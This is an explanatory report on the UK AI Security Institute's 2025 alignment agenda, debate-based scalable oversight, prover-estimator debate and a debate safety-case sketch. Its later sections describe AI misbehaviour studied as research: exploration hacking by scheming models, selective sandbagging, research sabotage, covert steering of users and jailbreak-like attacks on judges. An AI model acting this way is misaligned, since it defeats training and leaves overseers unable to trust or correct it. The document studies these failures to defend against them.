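# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 alignment agenda and its return to AI safety via debate

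## The agenda of May 2025: its aims, its method and its team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI systems and develops ways to reduce their risks. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. One of its teams works on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and do not try to cause harm. In May 2025 that team published a research agenda whose first aim was to train honest AI systems. The agenda used debate as its worked example, a method that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and the verdict of a judge, usually a human, determines their rewards in training. The hope is that telling the truth wins, because an opponent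 can expose a lie that the judge would miss alone.

Developers train today's AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This stops working when a task is too long or too hard for raters to check. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes as the search for ways to correctly reward desired behaviour when humans cannot efficiently judge it.

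That document, published on 6 May 2025, covers the whole institute's work, from cyber attacks to criminal misuse, and alignment is one section among many. The Alignment Team published its own, fuller post on 7 May, with Irving and Benjamin Hilton among the authors. On 8 May the team published a long argument for the safety of a system trained by debate, and four more posts on debate and related problems came out by the end of June. The team started from the view that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

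### From a proposal to a problem someone can fund

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Other industries already use them, and UK AISI took up the idea for AI in 2024. It concluded then that nobody could yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than existing ones, so it chose to write sketches that set out the argument and show where evidence is missing. The sketches would be detailed even where that meant guessing, because UK AISI thought readers would find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one.

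The Alignment Team turned this into a procedure for finding research problems. The team takes a proposal for aligning AI systems, such as debate, and writes down its main claim, for instance that a model trained this way is safe to use on a stated range of tasks. They break that claim into smaller supporting claims until it is clear which ones have evidence and which do not. They then restate the gaps as problems that people in established fields (complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science) can understand, and seek funding for specialists who do not yet work on alignment.

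Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the team, had explained the procedure in a talk two weeks earlier. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said that the case for debate needs a protocol in which every equilibrium is honest, and evidence that training has reached such an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state where neither debater gains by changing strategy. Pfau expected largely the same sub-problems to appear with a different oversight method.

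The team argued for working this way because the research needed coordination. A theorem about debate is not much use if nobody can run the protocol efficiently, and an efficient implementation still has to reward the right behaviour. Without coordination, researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test. The team thought a shared map of the problems would let groups work in parallel, and that those already on it could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field then had.

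For example, the case for debate depends on the claim that a debater who plays well wins by being correct. Obfuscated arguments leave a gap in this case because they contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, so the honest debater cannot point to it. In the team's formulation, a dishonest debater can produce such an argument in polynomial time (the work grows manageably with the size of the problem), while the honest debater would need exponential time to refute it, which soon becomes impossible. This does not establish whether AI debaters would actually find such arguments in training, so the team listed an experiment to build a dataset and see whether the arguments turn up in AI debates.

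The same gap also led to a mathematical problem. The team expected any repaired protocol to need stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of intermediate claims do not overturn the conclusion. Theorists already have "threshold theorems" for turning unstable computations into stable ones, and the open question is whether something similar holds for arguments in ordinary language. A complexity theorist can work on that without any view about AI risk. When UK AISI opened a grant fund that summer, it invited empirical tests of oversight protocols and named debate as an example.

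Other entries on the list came about in the same way:

| Gap in the case for debate | Problem as the team restated it |
|---|---|
| Human judges may be wrong in consistent ways | Design a protocol that stops debaters from exploiting those errors, even when nobody knows where they lie |
| Training may never reach the honest equilibrium | Extend learning theory, whose guarantees assume a simple (convex) training problem, towards real neural networks |
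| A model may pick among valid answers with a hidden aim | Find a way of sampling valid answers that leaves no room for such an aim |
| A single early mistake may doom a whole argument | Show that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding all mistakes |

The list was uneven, and the team conceded that many entries were not yet concrete enough to work on.

### Why honesty came first

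The team gave three reasons for starting with honesty, some stronger than others. A deceptive system can hide the information its overseers need, so superintelligent systems probably need to be honest, in at least some domains, to be safe. This claim is modest and hard to dispute. The team went further and suggested that people could prevent all sorts of harm by asking an honest system whether a plan might cause it. For that to work, the system would also have to be right about the plan's effects, since an honest system can still be mistaken.

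The team argued that honesty would also help with the rest of alignment, because people could hand that research to honest systems without fear of sabotage. It noted that an automated researcher could still be honest but wrong. Pfau had described a harder case for the argument, in which each of a model's responses is reasonable, but over many queries the model keeps its users away from a line of research it knows about, or leaves openings in their code for later misuse. It could do this without giving a false answer. A thoroughly honest model would admit to the steering if someone asked, so the argument holds if honesty extends to questions about the model's own aims, though a judge has the least evidence for assessing answers to those questions.

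The third reason was tractability. The team said that honesty is relatively easy to be precise about and in some cases verifiable, and that several existing programmes aim at roughly the same thing, including the Alignment Research Center's and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. This is in some tension with the post's list of open theoretical problems, which includes finding a formal definition of honesty and notes that debate currently "targets correctness, rather than honesty".

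An honest system reports what it believes, which may not be true. A debate judge has no access to the system's beliefs and can only reward the answer that survives the argument. The team's intuition was that honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A single answer can be correct without being honest, since a liar with false beliefs may tell the truth by accident, but a system that regularly misreports what it knows will not stay accurate for long. Debate therefore pursues honesty through the harder goal of correctness, which requires the system to find the truth as well as tell it. The team hoped that a good definition of honesty would let it relax debate's requirements for stability and computing power. If debate did deliver correct answers, though, it would also address the worry about systems that are honest but wrong.

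### Proofs as well as experiments

The team's other distinctive choice was to seek what it called asymptotic guarantees. The Alignment Team's post defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. *Our Research Agenda* words this slightly differently, saying that the guarantee holds once training has converged. The second wording makes it clearer that someone still has to show that training converges. For that, the team looked to experiments and learning theory, and in particular to ways of stopping a model from avoiding high-reward behaviour during training.

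Pfau argued against relying on experiments alone because test sets cover only some of the behaviour that matters, and nobody can list every case in advance. The team added that evidence from current models may be too weak to support claims about much stronger ones. Full formal verification would instead prove that a particular model obeys its specification on any input, for example that it only ever writes code without hidden backdoors. Pfau called this the best one could hope for but thought it looked hard. The asymptotic guarantee is a compromise that combines a mathematical argument that the training game has the right end point with data showing that training reached it.

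The team still saw a large role for experiments, and several ways to make them informative about future systems. One is sandwiching, in which a person working with a model tries to match someone more expert, who can then check the result. The team acknowledged that this method has a weakness, because tasks that humans can check may be unusually easy to align. In another approach, a red team instils bad goals in a model, and researchers who do not know how it did so apply the alignment method and measure what remains of those goals. Researchers can also use a safety case to isolate an assumption that they can test on today's models.

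The guarantees also have limits. Learning theory typically guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. If ε is one in a thousand, a model could still fail a thousand times in a million answers. Standard theory treats these failures as random, but a sufficiently capable model might choose where they occur, which would be much worse.

Resolution, which Irving and Pfau later co-founded, said in its 2026 launch post that guarantees of this kind exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that it was not trying to prove them for neural networks. It aims for proofs that rest on assumptions about training, and for practice that meets those assumptions as closely as possible. This is much weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests, though the 2025 post had already described safety cases of this type as a long way off.

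Irving has since defended the focus on theory in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI. He said that current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, so experiments on them cannot show what happens when far stronger systems argue at length. A mathematical model can at least describe that situation. He acknowledged that AI companies have decades of experience suggesting that experiments work, and that they may turn out to be right, but he thinks someone should also bet on theory.

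### In what sense a return to debate

Irving had never stopped working on debate. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. He later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, co-wrote a 2023 paper on debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and in June 2024 published a long post on debate and obfuscated arguments. When the agenda came out, Brown-Cohen was leading work at Google DeepMind on prover-estimator debate, a new protocol meant to avoid the problem.

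Debate gained new backing in May 2025, when a new government team made it the first case it would work through and intended to pay outsiders to help. Even so, the team was committed more to scalable oversight than to debate itself. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes debate as one of several existing alignment methods and scalable oversight as an open question.

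This looser commitment matters for an objection raised by a commenter on the post. The commenter did not expect debate to work, but welcomed the agenda because thinking about debate still led to sub-problems that would be broadly useful. However, the commenter worried that the agenda overlooked the possibility that some concepts may be too large to formalise first and apply afterwards. "Systematic human error" seemed to be one of them, because any error could count as systematic in a detailed enough model of people.

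Irving agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. On human error, he proposed something narrower than a full theory of human mistakes. The protocol would assume that people answer some unknown small fraction of questions wrongly, detect when some set of errors that small could change the final answer, and report uncertainty in those cases. He granted that this still requires a big assumption about humans. The proposal is a reasonable answer to the worry about human error, but it doesn't rebut the prediction that debate will fail. The agenda may not need it to, if enough of the sub-problems also apply to other approaches.

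### The fund, the departures and the new organisation

The method depended on funding outsiders, which AISI did through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic bodies. That was a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution's founders later gave the total as £30 million.

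In the fund's call for proposals, UK AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, because its teams and collaborators had worked on those areas. But none of the three projects it chose to showcase studies debate itself. One is an economists' study of incentives and information, and another is a Stanford project on making training more predictable. The closest to debate is LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This selection fits the aim of drawing in other fields better than it fits a drive to make one protocol work.

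A second round was due in summer 2026, according to the government's February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But UK AISI's page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

By then much of the team's scientific leadership had left. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and their AISI colleague Alex Holness-Tofts launched a nonprofit called Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn) to alignment. More of the AISI team joined them. Two weeks later the founders renamed the nonprofit Resolution, after discovering that a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had left AISI to move back to the United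 States for family reasons.

The strategy changed with the move to Resolution. Irving described the AISI programme as a bet on field building and Resolution as a pivot towards automation, with AI systems doing much of the research. He argued that theory suits this approach because machines can check proofs. Scalable oversight is now one area in a portfolio that also includes learning theory and the study of model personalities, and Irving said in the same interview that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is several times the total that the Alignment Project shared among 60 recipients. Experiments on debate also continue at Arcadia Alignment, a research group where Pfau has been an outside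 mentor.

Public sources do not establish whether Hilton or someone else has taken over Irving's role leading alignment research at AISI. An AISI job advertisement from June 2025 named Irving as the leader of the team's research. Hilton is not among Resolution's named founders, and an undated profile on the forum where the team posted its agenda lists Hilton as Head of Alignment at AISI.

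## How the debate game is meant to make honesty win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins, the other loses. A model typically trains by playing against itself, and afterwards it can answer questions without a debate.

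The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better to the judge. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather. A debater who abandons that line, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

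The possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. That path is informative because strong opponents chose it. Similarly, a spectator who couldn't judge an opening move in Go by itself can learn something about it from watching one game between two masters.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues formalized the game by replacing the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can answer only the questions in the class P, which are easy to solve. If one AI system proposes a solution x and H checks it, the pair can handle the class NP, where solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer to a question q is yes when there is some x that H accepts against every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement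 adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after a hundred splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

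The difficulty is that Bob must know the true counts to name the false half each time, and the theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. For this reason, "AI safety via debate" (2018) presented its complexity results as analogies and treated whether debate works with real models and people as an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" reported one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six random nonzero pixels. Two debaters, who saw the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate; with four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the dishonest debater did not have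 to name a digit in advance, accuracy after a debate was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so much of the benefit came from making that debater commit to one answer.

This is modest evidence. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations with full access to the judge. No debater facing a human will have that access. The baseline was random pixels rather than pixels picked by a single advocate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the opponent contributes.

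### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the game with people in all the roles, mostly on physics problems. At first, dishonest debaters were evasive or shifted the meaning of their words, but new rules prevented much of this. One rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know which branch of the argument the debate had followed. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported no fix for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater could often build.

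A dishonest debater can defend a false answer without knowing where the errors in their argument are. They pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. They argue that the subclaim holds and that it supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected so many plausible but false assumptions that the false answer follows easily.

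Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly shows that the number has factors without revealing them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says there are no factors below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number. If the debate moves to a smaller range, the claim that it contains no factor is almost certainly true, so the honest debater loses.

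The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it has an error somewhere in it. To the judge, both cases look like a long argument in which every step checked so far has held up. Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example itself would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that errors in a short proof are easier to find than factors. They saw no similar answer for the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to favour the honest side.

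They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have a fair chance of finding a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because overturning it would take many flaws. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, over six levels, a random path reaches a single hidden flaw on average once in a million debates.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out the entire argument step by step. An honest debater then needs only a polynomial amount of work, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments. However, the debaters must be able to produce the full argument, however long it is, so the method loses the saving in work that made recursive debate attractive.

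### The prover and the estimator

A later protocol keeps the recursion but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and a version dated 23 July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. In the corrected protocol the prover makes the argument and the estimator only assigns probabilities:

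1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small starting reward if a random draw at that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also gives each subclaim its own probability.
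4. A random draw from those probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as "the claim holds if most of the subclaims do", gives the result for the main claim. The prover wins or loses according to how far this result lies from the estimator's earlier probability, and in which direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2.
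6. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 0.8 for the original claim. A prover who called 0.3 too low gains 0.5 on average, multiplied by the weight of the round, and the estimator loses the same amount. The weights grow by a factor ρ each round, where ρ is a limit on how fragile the prover's arguments may be. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the starting reward is 1/256, the rounds count for 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human check counts for 1.

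Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the 2018 game, the opponent had to guess. Here, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will be true nine times in ten, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing by calling the probability too high or too low.

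Soundness is the guarantee that a dishonest prover cannot win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover strategy there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, d is the number of rounds of splitting, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power.

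The estimator only needs probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, so it does not have to solve the subclaims. Such probabilities are much easier to find when the prover can't solve the subclaims either. The proof constructs them by starting from uniform probabilities and repeatedly correcting errors that the prover's own strategy could be used to detect. The number of corrections depends on the number of subclaims and the precision required, and does not grow with the difficulty of the subclaims.

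The estimator may need far more computing power than "comparable" suggests. The bound on its size contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten, so the theorem is useful only when each claim splits into a few subclaims. Each correction in the proof also requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it by other means.

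### Stability, and the error in the first version

The other half of the theorem is completeness, which means an honest prover can win. The prover must know the answers to its own subclaims, and the argument must be stable. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

An argument that needs 100 independent steps is unstable. If the probability that each step is correct falls from 1 to 0.99, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a conclusion needs only a majority of 101 independent pieces of evidence to be correct, its probability stays within a billionth of 1 when the probability of each piece falls from 0.90 to 0.89.

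Without stability, an estimator could give a false probability for the main claim and hide the discrepancy in tiny errors spread across the subclaims. Stability means a large error in the main claim requires a noticeable error in at least one subclaim. An honest prover follows the largest error down the tree until the estimator contradicts itself or the claim reaches the human judge. Because the weights grow by ρ, the estimator loses more later than it gained by hiding the error. The honest prover then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, however powerful.

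The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim taken alone. The difference matters when subclaims fail together. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. An estimator could claim a 4% chance that a random quarter of the favourable studies are all wrong. Each favourable study then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the majority flips 4% of the time. The conditional probabilities can be far off in that 4% of cases, so a limit on them excludes such estimates, even though an estimator could still give them. Under the marginal definition, this argument has ρ = 4.

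The correction came from the theorists Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, and it changed the protocol as well as the definition. The estimator now gives a distribution over all combinations of answers, each subclaim carries its marginal probability into the next round, and ρ sets how the rewards grow. The main conclusion still holds in the corrected version. If stable arguments exist and the prover knows the answers to its subclaims on nearly all questions, then at equilibrium the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly, where ε is a chosen error tolerance. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can.

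The corrected definition also makes the example of 101 pieces of evidence less reassuring. If the pieces can fail together, the majority's probability could be as low as 0.80 when each piece has a probability of 0.90, and 0.78 when each has 0.89. The argument is still stable, but well short of near-certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making unstable arguments stable by taking a vote across independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on that independence, which the protocol does not check.

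### Barnes's objection

Soundness holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so a failure of stability makes the protocol less useful but does not make it reward lies. Barnes commented on the post that announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praising the mathematics but saying that the protocol did not solve the original problem. That problem, shown in examples from 2020, was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated dishonest ones. A judge can always avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rules out the honest ones. Any proof that needs all its steps to be correct would fail the stability condition.

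Pfau replied that Barnes might already have seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, but that the new result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscation. Barnes confirmed having always seen it that way. Irving agreed with Barnes's wider assessment and said the team wanted more experiments with people.

Barnes is right about what the theorem leaves unsolved, though the corrected version softens one point by allowing arguments in which all q subclaims must hold. Such arguments, which are the kind that caused the trouble in 2020, have a ρ of q, so the protocol rewards honesty no more strongly than it would if the opponent picked branches at random.

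How much this matters depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but that counterexamples were easy to find. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

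Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge and abilities, as copies of one model would. Letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context should help keep them matched. The guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, and Irving said that any result of this kind needs a condition ensuring that the estimator knows what the prover knows.

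### How many human judgments a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single faulty step, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with s elementary steps (logic gates), the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so a trillion steps would require at most about 43. For a million-bit input, the paper gives a figure of around 20 bits, which is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on every bit of the input. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the faulty step.

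The theorists who corrected the prover-estimator theorem dropped that assumption in October, in a new protocol they designed with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can either object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the first loses, or pick a subclaim at random using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers named as supporting it must be false examples, so a random pick among them finds one at least a quarter of the time. If the first debater instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, so the second debater can object.

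A debate with d levels of argument exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels with ρ = 4, that is at least 1 in 64, whereas checking every branch of a tree with 99 subclaims per claim would take about 970,000 human judgments. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The second debater no longer needs to know everything the first knows, only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

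But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol in this framework can use fundamentally fewer than ρᵈ queries if it can consult human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. Barnes's fragile honest arguments therefore still require many queries in any such protocol. The paper leaves open whether a debater's own ability to solve the subclaims could overcome this limit. That would be close to what Barnes had hoped for in 2025, a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be.

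## The safety case: from winning debates to safe deployment

Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, a developer still has to show that training found that strategy and that the resulting system is safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer could argue this and where the argument currently falls short. Earlier safety case sketches relied on the system being too weak to do serious harm, or on outside safeguards to contain it if it tried. Buhl and colleagues instead assume that the system could do serious harm and argue that it won't, mainly because of how its developers trained it.

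The system is a slightly superhuman language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy, the oracle, discusses research plans with staff and cannot run code. The other, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, such as how a computer-using agent should cache its context, and it can use the datacentre freely for about 12 hours. In that time it does work that would take humans one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre. Staff may not ask questions that depend on value judgements.

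The harm that Buhl and colleagues work through is research sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, plants bugs or reports false results. They leave malware, the agent's escape and the oracle's influence over staff to separate arguments. The case against sabotage rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
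3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. In this setting, errors at rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

### Whether training finds the best strategy

The first claim needs an equilibrium that holds against every change of strategy, but training normally gives evidence only of a local one, where small changes to the model no longer help. Developers can see signs of a local equilibrium when rewards level off. A commenter on the forum version of the sketch doubted that training would reach even a local equilibrium, and expected debaters to keep improving as long as training continued.

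To get from local to global, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that suitable models exist within realistic computing limits, and then evidence that training would find them. They have little such evidence. Algorithms can quickly solve games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds if every strategy can be listed in a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that.

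Training may also miss good strategies because the model avoids them. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only after the model has tried it and earned a reward. *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how a scheming model could exploit this by giving the best actions such a low probability that training never samples them. Suppose a debater could win by pointing out a security flaw, but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in each debate. Over a million training debates, the chance that the winning move appears at all is about one in a thousand. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may avoid the same counterarguments, and the debate would still look thorough to the judge.

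Buhl and colleagues believed that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but they called this "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates how training changes it, by assuming that a slightly superhuman model couldn't do it.

To rule out exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. One could take many samples from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much improvement further exploration should bring. One could also freeze one debater, train the other further, and see whether the frozen one starts to lose, though this test is weak if the debater still in training is also holding back. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to get robust guarantees. They still prefer this problem to detecting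 scheming, because it requires only a reward and an estimate of how much of it the model is passing up, not a definition of scheming.

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) proposes one route to a guarantee. When a model behaves well in one context but in some sense has information about a related context in which it would behave badly, the task is to find the second context. In a debate, this could be the continuation of the game after a counterargument that both sides have been avoiding. Finding it would probably require examining the model's internals, but anyone could confirm the result by running the model in that context and reading its output. Developers could run this compute-intensive search occasionally and use the results to train a classifier that needs less compute. No existing method can do the search. The definition of a bad context also has to exclude jailbreaks,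 because a model vulnerable to them will always produce bad output in some context.

The commenter who doubted convergence also argued that the sketch moves most of the alignment problem into this one requirement. If a model knew an arbitrary password that people could check but never guess, a complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the model reveal it. That means getting the model to share any knowledge people can verify, which the commenter thought was not obviously easier than aligning it.

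*Eliciting bad contexts* had already conceded that the idea arguably "sneaks in" a solution to inner alignment, the problem of making a model actually pursue the goal it was trained on. It argued that finding a bad context may be easier than extracting everything a model knows, because people can recognise a bad context when they see one. This does little to answer the commenter, whose argument was already limited to knowledge that people can verify. The sketch's limited scope is a better defence. The commenter thought that handling some cases of exploration hacking, at some levels of capability, was very doable, and the sketch assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman. But a developer who relies on that is making an empirical judgement about a particular model, which is weaker than a "guarantee".

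Researchers have since shown that the problem can occur. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on related ones. Frontier models without such training sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained. The first result shows that a model can resist training if someone has taught it to, but neither result shows how often a model would do so unprompted.

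*A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking* (Brown, Kirch and colleagues, 2026) divides the process by which reinforcement learning removes a bad behaviour into five steps. Training must present situations that trigger the behaviour, the model must sometimes behave differently, the difference must change the reward, the reward must change the model, and that change must carry over to other situations. The behaviour can survive if any step fails, including through ordinary flaws such as a noisy judge. In the paper's debate experiments, models told to underperform on health questions did so clumsily and lost reward for it, yet the behaviour persisted. Improvement on other questions had stopped carrying over to health questions, which training sampled only occasionally. An exploration guarantee based on average reward could miss this, since a rare topic barely affects the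 average.

### Whether the judge's verdicts track the truth

Nobody has an answer key for a superhuman system, so the second claim compares the system's answers with the output of a hypothetical process, M. In M, the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments is written out, and a human judge, or a model imitating one, assesses every path through it. M would take far too many resources to run. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires that trained debaters give nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers be true for most tasks, even under slight disturbances.

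The first part depends on the debate protocol. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which is useful only where arguments are stable, and Buhl and colleagues did not yet have evidence on how often they are. The second part depends on M itself, which could go wrong even with competent judges. A debater might use a term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Cross-examination would penalise the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

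Some true conclusions may also be impossible to argue for step by step, because they can be known only through pattern recognition built up over many examples. Another commenter similarly thought the most important questions would be hard, because judging whether it would be good to deploy the next AI system requires forecasting how a very complex world will respond. It is hard to see how a debate could come close to proving such a forecast.

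M also needs good human input. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggested measuring judges' accuracy in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. If a model imitates the judges, developers also need evidence that it does so faithfully. Buhl and colleagues hoped to show that such a model would be too weak to scheme, since it only has to match human judgement.

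They expected human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and later evidence supports this. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They reported that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

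Wei Dai, commenting on the sketch, worried about how judges would handle questions unlike any they had seen before. A person may give a confused answer to such a question or need a long time for philosophical reasoning, and a debater might find an unusual input that works on the judge like a jailbreak. This could happen to real or simulated judges, both during and after training.

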